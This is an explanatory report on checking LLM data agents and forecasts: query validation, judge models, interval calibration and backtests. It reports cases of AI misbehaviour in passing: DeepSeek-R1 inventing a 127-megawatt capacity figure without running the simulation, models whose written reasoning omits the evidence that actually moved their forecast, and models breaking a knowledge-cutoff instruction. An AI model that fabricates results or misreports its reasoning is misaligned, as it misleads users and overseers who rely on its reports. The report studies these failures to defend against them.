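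Ai ran 38 questions three times each. Ai's system answered 37 correctly every time, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL from the schema. Across the 114 runs, Ai's system refused once and gave no wrong answers, while the other model gave 29 answers graded as wrong.

Ai does not credit this gain to the SQL-writing code alone, because the model working from the schema did not receive the approved definitions and Ai developed the system while examining the same questions. Ai also excluded six questions after seeing the results, mostly because their reference queries were faulty or incompatible. With all 44 questions included, Ai's system answered 38 consistently and the model working from the schema answered 22.

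Ye's test is a closer comparison because it held the definitions constant. Ye turned them into prepared database views, which are stored queries that behave like tables, and these gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Models that looked up the same definitions and wrote their own SQL answered between 61% and 95% of those questions correctly, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. Prepared calculations may therefore become less valuable as models improve, although a 5% error rate could still be too high for a company's published accounts.

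### A figure with no calculation behind it

Definitions and query checks have no effect if the model answers without running a query. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes such a case in an assistant for electricity networks. Engineers use it to assess whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect at a particular point without overloading equipment or disturbing the voltage. The language model is supposed to request a simulation and explain the results.

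During development, someone asked DeepSeek-R1 for the maximum load at one point on a standard test network. It answered about 127 megawatts without running the simulation. When the simulation was run, it gave a limit of 3.9 megawatts. The invented figure was about 33 times too high, but it had the units and format of a real result.

Shamseldein added three defences:

- The prompt tells the model not to state specific values for the network unless they came from a simulation in the current conversation or are well-known published standards.
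- Before the language model receives a question, code looks for requests about maximum capacity and sends them straight to the simulation. If the user has not stated the type of connection, the software asks for it.
- After the model replies, code searches for phrases such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no analysis tool has run for that reply, it adds a warning and suggests a simulation.

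For a capacity question, the simulation starts from a range such as 0 to 500 megawatts and tests the midpoint. If that load is safe, it searches the upper half; otherwise it searches the lower half. It repeats this until it has found the limit to within 1 megawatt, which takes eight or nine tests.

When code routes a question to the simulation, the model cannot skip that step, as it could if it were only instructed to run it. But the code protects only the questions it recognizes. The final check covers more kinds of question, though it adds a warning instead of removing the number, and it can miss unusual phrasing.

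Shamseldein tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on eight capacity questions each, with the routing and the final check switched on and off. Both models ran the simulation every time, even with both defences off, and the software detected no invented figures. The test therefore does not show that these defences prevent fabrication. The instructions remained in place throughout, and eight questions are too few to reveal a rare failure. With both defences on, the average response time fell from 94 to 28 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 and from 36 to 25 seconds for DeepSeek-V3.

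Another gap in the final check is that it records whether an analysis tool ran, but not whether each number came from that tool's output. In an ordinary business report, it would miss a mistake in a figure like the furniture manager's 12.5%, which the model calculated itself after running a query. Shamseldein proposes tracing each number back to the tool call that produced it. For a percentage like this one, the software would also have to repeat the calculation.

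## Checking an analysis before the user sees it

Tracing a number back to a tool call shows where it came from, but the call itself may have been wrong. If the furniture company's assistant adds up list prices, the $5.1 million in its reply really does come from the database. Software can check four separate things before it shows an answer:

| Check | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The code runs | The query uses a column that does not exist |
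| The steps fit the data | The query filters for "Northern", but the column contains "North" |
| The steps fit the question | The query adds up list prices, but the company subtracts discounts and refunds |
| The sentence fits the result | Revenue fell by $0.6 million, but the reply reports a rise |

The $5.1 million reply passes every check except the one against the question.

### How often the checks disagree

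In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured several of these properties on the same queries. They propose that a model first write an execution contract, a structured list of the tables, joins, filters, grouping and formula it intends to use. If a user asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts, the contract would include a filter that removes those accounts, and code could then check that the query contains that filter.

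Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote SQL for 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark, either directly, after a short summary of the steps, or after a contract. Code then compared the joins, filters and calculations in each query with those in BIRD's reference query.

| Out of 100 questions | SQL only | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query ran | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| The steps passed the check | 39 | 43 | 40 |
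| The answer was correct | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| The answer was correct but the steps failed the check | 11 | 13 | 11 |

More than half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. Some of these queries may have given the right answer by luck, as the repair shop's faulty query would in a month when every order has one line. Others were probably valid but written in a way the checking code didn't recognize.

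The check was also a poor guide to correctness. Across the three methods, 25% of the 122 queries that passed it gave the correct answer, compared with 28% of the 127 that ran but failed it. Errors in BIRD's answer key may explain part of this result.

In ordinary use there is no reference query, so code can compare a query only with the contract, which the same model also writes. If the contract defines revenue as the sum of list prices, a query that adds up list prices will match it even if that definition is wrong.

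The summaries did not always describe the queries accurately either. When the model wrote a summary first, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. A user who approved the summary could therefore have approved a different calculation from the one the database ran.

### How RADAR checks steps against the data

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, a system that checks each step of an analysis against what the software has already observed in the data. RADAR first searches the available files for relevant material. It records where each piece came from and how much of that file it has inspected.

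The model then uses eight typed operations, which are requests with fixed fields. A "Query" request, for example, contains the SQL, the names of the input tables and a name for the result. A "Probe" request specifies a table and some of its columns, and returns their values, ranges and share of blanks. Other types load files, run Python code or submit the final answer.

After each operation, RADAR saves an execution record with the request, its inputs and what came back, such as the column names and the number of rows. When a later request uses the same table, code can check the new request against this record.

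One benchmark task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An existing agent combined the two lists without specifying which rows belonged together. With lists of products and customers, the mistake would look like this in SQL:

```sql
SELECT p.product, c.customer
FROM top_products p, top_customers c;
```

The database pairs every product with every customer, so it returns 5 × 5 = 25 rows. The query runs normally and the table looks tidy, but most of its rows pair entries with different ranks. On the same task, RADAR rejected the request before it ran because its records showed that both inputs had several rows and the request had no pairing condition. In such cases, RADAR prompts the model to add a condition or confirm that every combination is intended. The model then paired the entries by rank, which gives five rows.

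In another example, the model writes a query that filters a table for `country = 'United States'`. An earlier probe listed every value in that column, and the only ones are "USA" and "Canada". The filter cannot match any row, so RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values.

RADAR can reject the filter only because the list is complete. A preview of the first 20 rows might also show only "USA" and "Canada" while "United States" appears in row 5,000. Rejecting the query on the basis of that preview could block a correct analysis. RADAR therefore counts the different non-blank values in the column, *d*, and applies the rule only if two conditions hold:

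> 0 < d ≤ τ, and the list contains exactly d different values

Here τ (tau) is the largest number of values that a probe will list in full. If the column has three different values and the list contains two, RADAR skips the rule and lets the query run. It does the same when it cannot interpret the SQL's structure, so a query that passes may have had little checking.

A checker that relies on incomplete evidence can raise false alarms. The program in Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* (2026) checks shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the part that looks up a command's options in the tool's help text, which does not always list every option.

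Some suspicious results are correct. For example, a query may return no rows because there were no sales. When a query returns no rows, RADAR sends the model information about the filter values and the columns used in the join, and the model can then revise the query or keep it.

### What RADAR caught and what it missed

Yan and colleagues also audited DS-STAR, an earlier agent, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs (69.8%) it returned a wrong result that looked normal and reported no failure. DS-STAR already verified its plans repeatedly by having a model examine the code and results, so that review had missed these errors.

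They then ran RADAR on the same tasks with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Runs that delivered no answer | 84 | 24 |
| Deliveries with a silent error in choosing the data | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Deliveries with a silent error in transforming the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |

Transformation errors, such as the 25-row table, fell from about 120 to 38. This drop accounts for roughly 70% of the total reduction. Errors in choosing the data fell only from about 171 to 161.

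RADAR's checks miss most errors in choosing data because the wrong data can be valid. For example, the same rule that rejects "United States" would accept "Canada" even if the user had asked about the USA. Similarly, if the furniture manager asks for the North region's October revenue, the query might select the South region or count orders by invoice date. The "South" value and the invoice date column both exist in the data, so nothing in the execution records conflicts with the query. The query conflicts with the manager's question or the company's definition of revenue, and RADAR relies on the language model to interpret both.

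Helping the model find the right material reduced silent errors at least as much as checking its steps. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when the checks, feedback and automatic repairs were switched off, and to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made, when only the initial search of the files' contents was removed. Similarly, the information in GROUND's prompt seems to have contributed more than its validation code.

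On DABStep, the card payments benchmark, accuracy rose from 32.9% with DS-STAR to 52.4% with RADAR, although it fell from 86.1% to 80.6% on the easy questions. RADAR also completed the 104 tasks in the KramaBench benchmark for $1.16 in total, at an average of 89 seconds each, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR.

RADAR still made silent errors on 27% of the 1,054 tasks. The true share of wrong answers is probably higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and left out those that were partly right.

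### When a tool returns the wrong result

RADAR's rules depend on accurate observations. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested what agents do when a tool runs normally but returns false information. Their software changed the tool's output but not the source tables. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered output gave that figure for Store A. An agent could discover the mistake by checking the original rows.

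Three agents built on a GPT model answered between 92% and 99% of 118 tasks correctly when their tools were accurate. When the tools' output was altered, their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Checking would have been easy, because the tables in the main tests had at most 12 rows.

Tao and Yin then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare ways of recovering from one altered result:

| Method | Tasks answered correctly | Average time |
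|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| A fresh second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same check, with a list of things to look for | 97% | 40 seconds |

A plain retry did at least as well as explicit checking. Similarly, in Necula's Eurostat test, plain retries repaired programs about as often as supplying error messages did. But the software altered only the first relevant result, so the second attempt could get accurate data. The grading may also exaggerate the differences. On a sample of 20 tasks, the automatic grader scored the method that checked the first answer at 80%, while human graders scored it at 100%.

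In a smaller experiment, recovery depended heavily on whether the second attempt had accurate data. When it did, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded. When the data still contained the false value, none of the 96 retries and reviews succeeded.

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later results could be altered too. In 101 of them, the agent checked its answer and still gave the wrong one. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but an automatic search found the correct answer in only one of those trials. The trials therefore give little sign that the agents ignored good evidence.

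If a query meant to calculate revenue adds up list prices instead, running it again repeats the error. A useful check needs another source, such as the approved definition of revenue or the finance department's total.

Even when accurate data are available, models often fail to look for them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, placed plausible wrong values at 167 points in online shopping workflows. Calling the tool again would return the correct value. Ten recent models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with correct values, but only 28% to 40% with wrong ones. They detected only 21% to 34% of the errors. When the tool reported a failure instead, they completed 51% to 56% of the tasks.

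Models sometimes noticed an error and still gave a wrong answer. After noticing an error, they completed 66% of the tasks when they called the tool again and 39% when they did not. Some obtained the right value and later replaced it with their own assumption. An extra instruction to question every tool result made three models notice more errors, but it improved their final answers much less. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but did not complete more tasks.

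### Asking a second model

A second model can compare a query with the question, which RADAR's rules cannot do, but it may also reject good queries.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, audited GPT-4o-mini's checks of queries about telecom customers. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the model had flagged as wrong. It had rejected 77.1% of the correct queries and missed 14.3% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected fewer of the correct queries (4.7%) but missed more of the wrong ones (35.7%).

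Most of GPT-4o-mini's false alarms involved one column, which contained the codes A, B, C, D, E and z, all of them legitimate. When a sample of the results included E or z, the model treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for including "invalid grades". Hiding the sample prevented most of these false alarms, but the model then missed 60% of the wrong queries.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 queries and 85 are right. At the audited rates, GPT-4o-mini would approve about 22 queries, 2 of them wrong, and GPT-5.4-mini would approve about 86, 5 of them wrong. GPT-5.4-mini would miss more errors, but users would get four times as many answers, with an error rate of 6% instead of 10%. The rates come from a sample weighted towards disputed cases, so both models would probably do better on ordinary queries.

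Stronger models were much more reliable. The researchers measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 200 randomly chosen queries, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93 and the open model Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.94, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen cost about 1/300 as much per call as Opus. So a good checker can be inexpensive, but a company has to test it on its own data.

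Adding checkers helps only if they are good. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of 154 cases, so combining them made the results worse. A panel of GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus was more useful. All three agreed on 89.7% of the 234 disputed queries, and Liu and colleagues recommend sending the rest to a person. The panel's agreement with the human labels was 0.79 on the queries it decided, compared with 0.73 when a majority vote decided all of them.

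Requiring unanimous approval can also block correct analyses. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of older open models on 492 queries for an online shop. Some single models accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, because any member could block a query.

A panel offers less protection if its members make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge also shared errors, so passing doubtful cases from one kind to the other helped little. In Richardson's test, combining GPT-4o with Claude helped, but that advantage could shrink as models improve.

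Checking a long analysis is harder than checking one query. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre zone on a map. The program ran and saved an image without the zone, and a model that reviewed the step marked it correct.

Qiu and colleagues tested checkers by having a model attempt each DABStep question 16 times and letting the checker choose one attempt. Choosing the most common answer gave 38.0% accuracy. Six existing models that check individual steps did worse, at 24% to 34%. The researchers' own checker, which can run code on the data, reached 40.9%. Access to the data helped, but the gain over choosing the most common answer was a modest 2.9 percentage points. The new checker used about 21,000 tokens and 25 seconds per check, compared with 7,000 tokens and 15 seconds for one of the existing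 checkers.

Ordinary code can sometimes catch wording mistakes that a model misses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts tested hypotheses and labelled each one supported or unsupported. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the label contradicted the direction of the result, and an AI auditor did not catch these errors consistently. The researchers corrected them with code that compared the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction. A similar check could catch a reply that reports a rise in revenue when the database shows a fall, as long as the software stores the claimed direction separately from the sentence.

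### What human reviewers add

A reviewer who knows the business may recognize that a revenue figure should exclude refunds even if nobody has written the rule down. But the marketing and sales staff in Virk and Liu's study missed serious flaws despite warnings and a bonus, so asking any available colleague to look over an analysis is not enough.

Experts also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues used their AI judges to examine 106 expert-written reference queries in BIRD, and human reviewers confirmed likely errors in 23 to 27 of them. For a question about the oldest person, the reference query returned the youngest. Qwen flagged 85% of the 27 suspected errors, but this figure may be too high because the reviewers looked only at queries that at least one judge had flagged.

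People and models agree more readily about which of two queries is better than about whether a single query is right. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026), models agreed with experts at Amazon in 83% of the cases where the experts had a clear preference. Comparing two queries is an easier test because the better one can still be wrong.

Expert review may also leave the user's question unsettled. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 160 analyses of four research questions. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of them. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics were assigned to each of 40 analyses, and 78% of those 40 were approved by at least two reviewers. Yet analyses that passed reached opposite conclusions from the same data, because several methods were defensible. If the furniture manager asks whether a price rise reduced sales, a reviewer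 can approve the method without knowing that another sound method would give the opposite answer.

Human time is the scarcest of these resources. Code can check every query at little cost, while checking with a model adds the expense and delay of at least one more call. Sending people only the cases on which models disagree saves time, but they will never see a mistake that all the models make. A company that does this should therefore also have someone check a random sample of the answers the models approved.

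## Forecasts and explanations of forecasts

In early November 2026, a reviewer can check the furniture company's October revenue, but no database or second model can confirm the forecast that its revenue from January to March will be $13.1 million. Xu, Tang and colleagues' survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that software can reject a malformed forecast or one that contradicts its own reasoning, but cannot verify the prediction. Until the end of March, the manager can judge the forecast only by its method, the method's past record and the uncertainty stated in the reply.

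### Wrong, fabricated and overconfident forecasts

Suppose a revenue forecast comes with an 80% interval of $11.9 million to $14.3 million. Revenue should fall inside such intervals about four times in five. If the company takes in $11.6 million, the forecast was wrong, but even a sound method misses about one time in five.

A fabricated forecast is a figure that a language model writes without running any forecasting method. It may be close to the actual value, but a manager who uses it has no calculation to inspect and probably no record of how accurate similar guesses have been.

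An overconfident forecast understates its uncertainty. Suppose a statistical program forecasts revenue, and an assistant reports the result as "Revenue next quarter should be about $13.1 million". The reply is overconfident because it leaves out the range. A forecast that includes a range is also overconfident if the range is too narrow.

Forecasts can also contain silent errors, which people can find immediately. In early November, the orders table holds only a few days of November sales. If the assistant passes monthly totals to the forecasting program and includes November as a full month, the program will treat the low total as a collapse in sales. Omni avoids this by forecasting the rest of the current period separately.

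### When the language model writes the numbers

The simplest design gives a language model the past values and asks it to write the future ones. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of numerical series and can forecast a new series without further training. One of its benchmarks, Time-MMD, pairs data from nine fields with written reports. The table compares Chronos, a foundation model that was given only the numbers, with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that reasoned about the numbers and the report before writing its forecast. It gives average squared errors on a standardized scale, so lower is better.

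| Field | Chronos | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Energy | 1.8 | 33.3 |
| Health | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| Agriculture | 35.0 | 0.9 |
| Food aid | 169.4 | 120.8 |

Chronos was not always the more accurate model. In agriculture, a few wildly inaccurate forecasts account for most of its error, and the test used only one random draw from Chronos per forecast. In food aid, the test period contained a surge far outside the range of the earlier data, and both models failed.

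Other language models made much larger errors. The health series gives the percentage of patients with flu-like illness, which ranges from 0% to 8%. Llama 3.1 8B predicted patient counts instead, and its average squared error was about 300 trillion. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the error to the written reports, which contained no figures to indicate the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt also listed the past percentages.

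All four language models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and current leading models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But there is other evidence against the design. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that language models prompted to forecast often did poorly because they were sensitive to noise in the data. Xu and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown language models to be better than specialized models at extending a series of numbers.

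### When the language model chooses the method

A language model can instead choose and run forecasting programs. Garza and Rosillo (2025), in *TimeCopilot*, describe an open-source system that works in three steps:

1. The software measures features of the series, such as its trend and seasonal pattern.
2. The language model proposes candidate methods, starting with simple ones, and the software tests them on past data. The model tries more complex methods only if it needs them.
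3. The language model picks the method with the best results, runs it and explains the forecast.

A user can see which methods TimeCopilot tried and how each one performed. TimeCopilot did very well on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with more than 144,000 series, but that result came from a fixed combination of three foundation models. It does not show whether the language model chooses methods well or explains them accurately.

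Omni's forecasting feature, which is still in beta, also leaves the calculation to ordinary code. Omni says its deterministic functions are more accurate than simple spreadsheet calculations. Determinism makes a forecast easier to audit but doesn't make it more accurate, since a function that always predicts zero is also deterministic.

Leaving the arithmetic to code prevents the mistake with the flu percentages, but the language model still chooses the inputs. If it passes list prices to the program, the manager will get a sound forecast of the wrong quantity.

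### What written context can add

Past sales don't show that a large customer has just cancelled its contract, but a language model might be able to read about it in an email or news report. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 tasks whose text contains information missing from the past values. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had the best score of any system when it reasoned before writing the forecast, with errors 13% to 20% lower than those of the two foundation models. The other three language models did 27% to 134% worse than the better foundation model.

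The researchers' own system lets a language model use the text without writing any of the forecast's values. For each stretch of the forecast, a foundation model proposes eight continuations, and a language model ranks them by how well they fit the text. The foundation model then extends a promising candidate to the end of the period, and the language model scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9. The software repeats this 64 times and uses the scores to decide which candidates to explore.

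This reduced errors on Context-is-Key by 1% to 6% compared with the foundation model alone. Adding misleading sentences from unrelated tasks raised errors by about 2%, compared with 20% to 29% when the language model wrote the numbers.

Gains on Time-MMD were as high as 60%, but the text may not account for much of the improvement. The new system generated 64 forecasts and, from the highest-scoring ones, chose one near the middle of the group, while the foundation model used a single random draw. The main comparison did not include a version that took the middle forecast without using a language model.

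The language model also can't select a good forecast if none of the candidates is good, for example when the company is about to close half its shops and no candidate shows a large fall. Selection is slow too, taking about 80 to 120 seconds per forecast, compared with half a second for asking a language model directly.

The wider evidence on text is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and a larger study that found a benefit. They also describe systems that improved just as much when researchers replaced the text with meaningless filler. A company that wants to use text should therefore test its forecasts with the real text, with irrelevant text and with no text. Text is most likely to help when it contains information that has not yet affected the numbers, such as a planned promotion.

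### Testing the intervals

One test of a forecasting method is to count how often its intervals contain the outcome. Suppose the software has stored 100 forecasts with 80% intervals, and 60 of the outcomes fell inside. About 80 should have. If each outcome had an independent 80% chance of falling inside, 60 or fewer would do so about four times in a million, so the intervals are too narrow.

The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a small sample. If 6 of 10 outcomes fell inside, the intervals could easily be sound, because sound intervals would produce a result at least that low 12% of the time by chance. A company that forecasts one total per quarter would need years to collect enough results. It can add forecasts for each region and product line, but these are not independent, since one recession could push all the outcomes outside their intervals.

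Software can use past errors to correct the intervals. The manager's range extends $1.2 million on either side of $13.1 million. If about 80 of the last 100 comparable forecasts were within $1.9 million of the outcome, a better range would be $11.2 million to $15.0 million. This is a simple form of conformal prediction, described earlier for text-to-SQL. Nixtla's *Prediction Intervals* explains that the company's forecasting model TimeGPT uses conformal methods, and *CP-LLM* proposes one for forecasts by language models. Here too, the guarantee holds only on average and assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

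Coverage alone is not enough. A range of $0 to $100 million would contain the company's quarterly revenue every time but be useless for planning. Between two methods with accurate coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested five time-series foundation models and found that they were better calibrated than two competitive baselines and were not consistently overconfident or underconfident.

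Language models that forecast events state probabilities, which need the same kind of test. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to answer questions about future news events. Answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. A probe that read the model's internal activations had about half the calibration error of its stated confidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes the opposite problem, excessive caution, in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents. A company therefore has to measure whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it.

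### Comparing the forecast with a naive one

The second test asks whether the method is better than a very simple rule. For a seasonal business, a reasonable naive forecast is the revenue from the same quarter a year earlier. The software hides a recent stretch of data, forecasts it from what came before, and compares both forecasts with what happened. This is a backtest. The following figures for the North region are invented, in millions of dollars:

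| Quarter | Actual revenue | Naive forecast | Naive error | Program's forecast | Program's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| January to March 2026 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| April to June 2026 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| July to September 2026 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| Average error | | | 0.6 | | 0.4 |

The program's average error is 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6) of the error from the naive forecast, which copies last year's figure, so the program improves on that forecast. A ratio above 100% would mean the manager would have done better with the naive forecast.

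The test has to match the manager's request. The manager is asking in early November about a quarter that starts in January, so each test forecast should use only data available about two months before its quarter. Data from right up to the start of the quarter would give the test forecast an unfair advantage. The software also has to test on several periods. Four quarters are too few to show that a method is reliable, and if the software tries 50 methods on the same four quarters, one may do best by luck. Testing the chosen method on a final stretch of data that wasn't used to choose it gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

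### When a backtest contains the answer

A backtest is misleading if the forecaster has information that was not available at the time. The furniture company subtracts refunds from revenue, and customers may return October orders in December. A backtest that starts in early November but uses today's refund column includes returns that had not yet happened. To avoid this, the company has to keep dated copies of its data.

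Language models are hard to test on past events because their training text may describe the outcomes. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) examines whether telling a model to ignore later events solves this problem. In one example, the prompt gave US interest rates, growth and inflation as of May 2005, asked for the interest rate a year later, and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except those statistics. A second prompt kept the same statistics and cutoff but dated the statistics to early 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make about the same forecast in both cases, because it would use no information about either date beyond the figures in the prompt.

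The researchers did this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and three economic measures, with 100 forecasts for each real and fake date. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for every measure. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With statistics from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one, usually because they treated the real figures as the start of a recession.

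A failed test does not prove that a model used the outcome. The model might be reacting to the year 2030 itself, although the researchers' additional checks suggest that this explains only part of the difference. It might also be using events between the cutoff and the forecast date, which breaks the instruction but does not reveal the outcome. The researchers found a clearer case in a second test, where the cutoff and the forecast date were the same. Qwen3 was asked to forecast from August 2008 and referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

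The furniture company's sales are probably not in any model's training data, but text about the 2020 lockdowns may be. If a language model trained on that text "forecasts" the company's 2020 revenue, its backtest will look more accurate than its future forecasts will be. The safest test uses only outcomes from after the model's release. A conventional statistical program avoids this problem if the software gives it only the data available at the forecast date. Time-series foundation models may still have the problem, because their training data can include the public series used to test them.

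### Rules for declining to forecast

The earlier threshold rule depends on an answer's chance of being right. A sales forecast is almost never exactly right, so the software needs limits on the method's performance instead. For the furniture company, they might look like this:

| Check | Possible limit | Response if the request fails |
|---|---|---|
| History | At least three full years of monthly data | Show past sales without a forecast |
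| Horizon | No further ahead than the backtests covered | Forecast up to that point and decline the rest |
| Error compared with a naive forecast | Below 100% | Offer last year's figure, labelled as such |
| Interval coverage | At least 75 of the last 100 outcomes inside 80% intervals | Widen the intervals and test them again |
| Source of the figure | A recorded run of a forecasting program | Remove the figure |

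The numbers are examples. A business with little seasonal variation might need less history, and one that orders stock based on its forecasts might want an error well below that of the naive forecast. Ordinary code can apply all five limits, so the software does not need a language model to recognize a bad request. If the manager asks for revenue in 2035, the horizon limit will block the forecast, even if the model could have written a confident one.

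Published descriptions of forecasting tools cover some of these points. TimeCopilot tests its candidates on past data and starts with simple methods. Garza and Rosillo describe how it chooses the best candidate, but they don't describe it declining to forecast when even the best one is poor. Omni's page on forecasting specifies no minimum history, maximum horizon, interval or backtest, and its suggested questions include "Where is this metric headed?" The functions may have limits that the page does not mention, so a buyer would need to ask.

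These limits are reliable only if the future resembles the past. A method can pass every check in November and fail in January because a competitor opens next door. The manager may also change the outcome by acting on the forecast, for example by running a sale to prevent a predicted fall. The software should still save each forecast and later show it beside the actual result, so that users can learn how far to trust its forecasts.

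### Explaining a forecast

A sound forecast can come with an invented explanation. Suppose the program forecasts revenue of $13.1 million for January to March by adding 4% for recent growth to last year's $12.6 million. If the assistant writes that revenue will rise "because customers are buying garden furniture earlier", the forecast is still sound, but the explanation is fabricated, because the program had no information about why customers buy. An accurate explanation would describe the calculation, and code could write it from the program's record.

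Managers often want forecasts explained, and analysts usually do this by connecting them to events. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt, 2026) describes a framework that automates this work and ties the explanations to evidence. First, a language model reads old analyst reports and lists the factors they used, such as unemployment, with a supporting passage for each. The software discards any factor that lacks a supporting passage. People then help match groups of factors to data or news searches. For a new forecast, the software converts the relevant data into short descriptions of trends and changes, adds summaries of news published before the report date, and asks a language model to write an explanation from this material.

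In the main case study, the framework explained one-week forecasts of the NASDAQ-100, an index of US shares. The researchers compared 100 explanations by GPT-4o mini with analysts' reports from the same weeks. Another language model checked each claim against a list of economic rules and flagged contradictions. Adding the data descriptions reduced the contradiction rate from 8.7% to 6.5%, while adding only news had almost no effect. An AI judge preferred the analysts' reports in 70% of comparisons and GPT-4o mini's explanations in 15%. A stronger model, o3, did better, but the researchers generated only five explanations with it.

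The second case study used freight rates and data from Vortexa, a company that analyses energy shipping. Its analysts liked o3's explanations about as much as those written by analysts.

These results concern how consistent and persuasive the explanations are, not whether they are true. For instance, one rule is that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause share prices to rise, but an explanation could satisfy that rule and still name the wrong cause.

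The framework also receives a finished forecast, so it can cite accurate unemployment figures to explain a prediction from a program that never used them. The explanation then covers why the index might rise, but not why the program predicted a rise. Both kinds of explanation can be useful, but the framework should make clear which one it is giving. For the furniture manager, it could explain that the forecast was extrapolated from past sales, then separately list some events that might affect the outcome.

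### Whether the stated reasons drove the forecast

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its own forecast. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which reads news articles before it predicts an event. They removed one article at a time and measured how far the stated probability moved, and whether the reasoning changed more than it normally did when the model answered the same prompt again.

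Removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation, so a reader would not have known from it that the article mattered. This share is uncertain because the researchers averaged only three replies per prompt, and some of the shifts in probability may have been due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

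The model's reasoning more often showed the influence of false evidence. When the researchers inserted a misleading article into each of 489 questions, the model followed and cited the article in 81% of them, and followed it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. Its reasoning would have helped a reader trace the mistake, but the model still followed most of the false articles.

A larger version of the model seemed to settle much of its forecast before it began reasoning. The researchers made it answer immediately, and on 67% of the main test questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and barely changed the model's stated confidence.

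Both models predict news events, so the 23% does not apply directly to revenue forecasts. But an assistant that writes a revenue forecast itself could have the same problem. If it bases the forecast on an email about a cancelled contract but mentions only seasonal demand in its explanation, the manager will not know to check whether the cancellation is real. The software can test for this by removing the email and asking for the forecast again.
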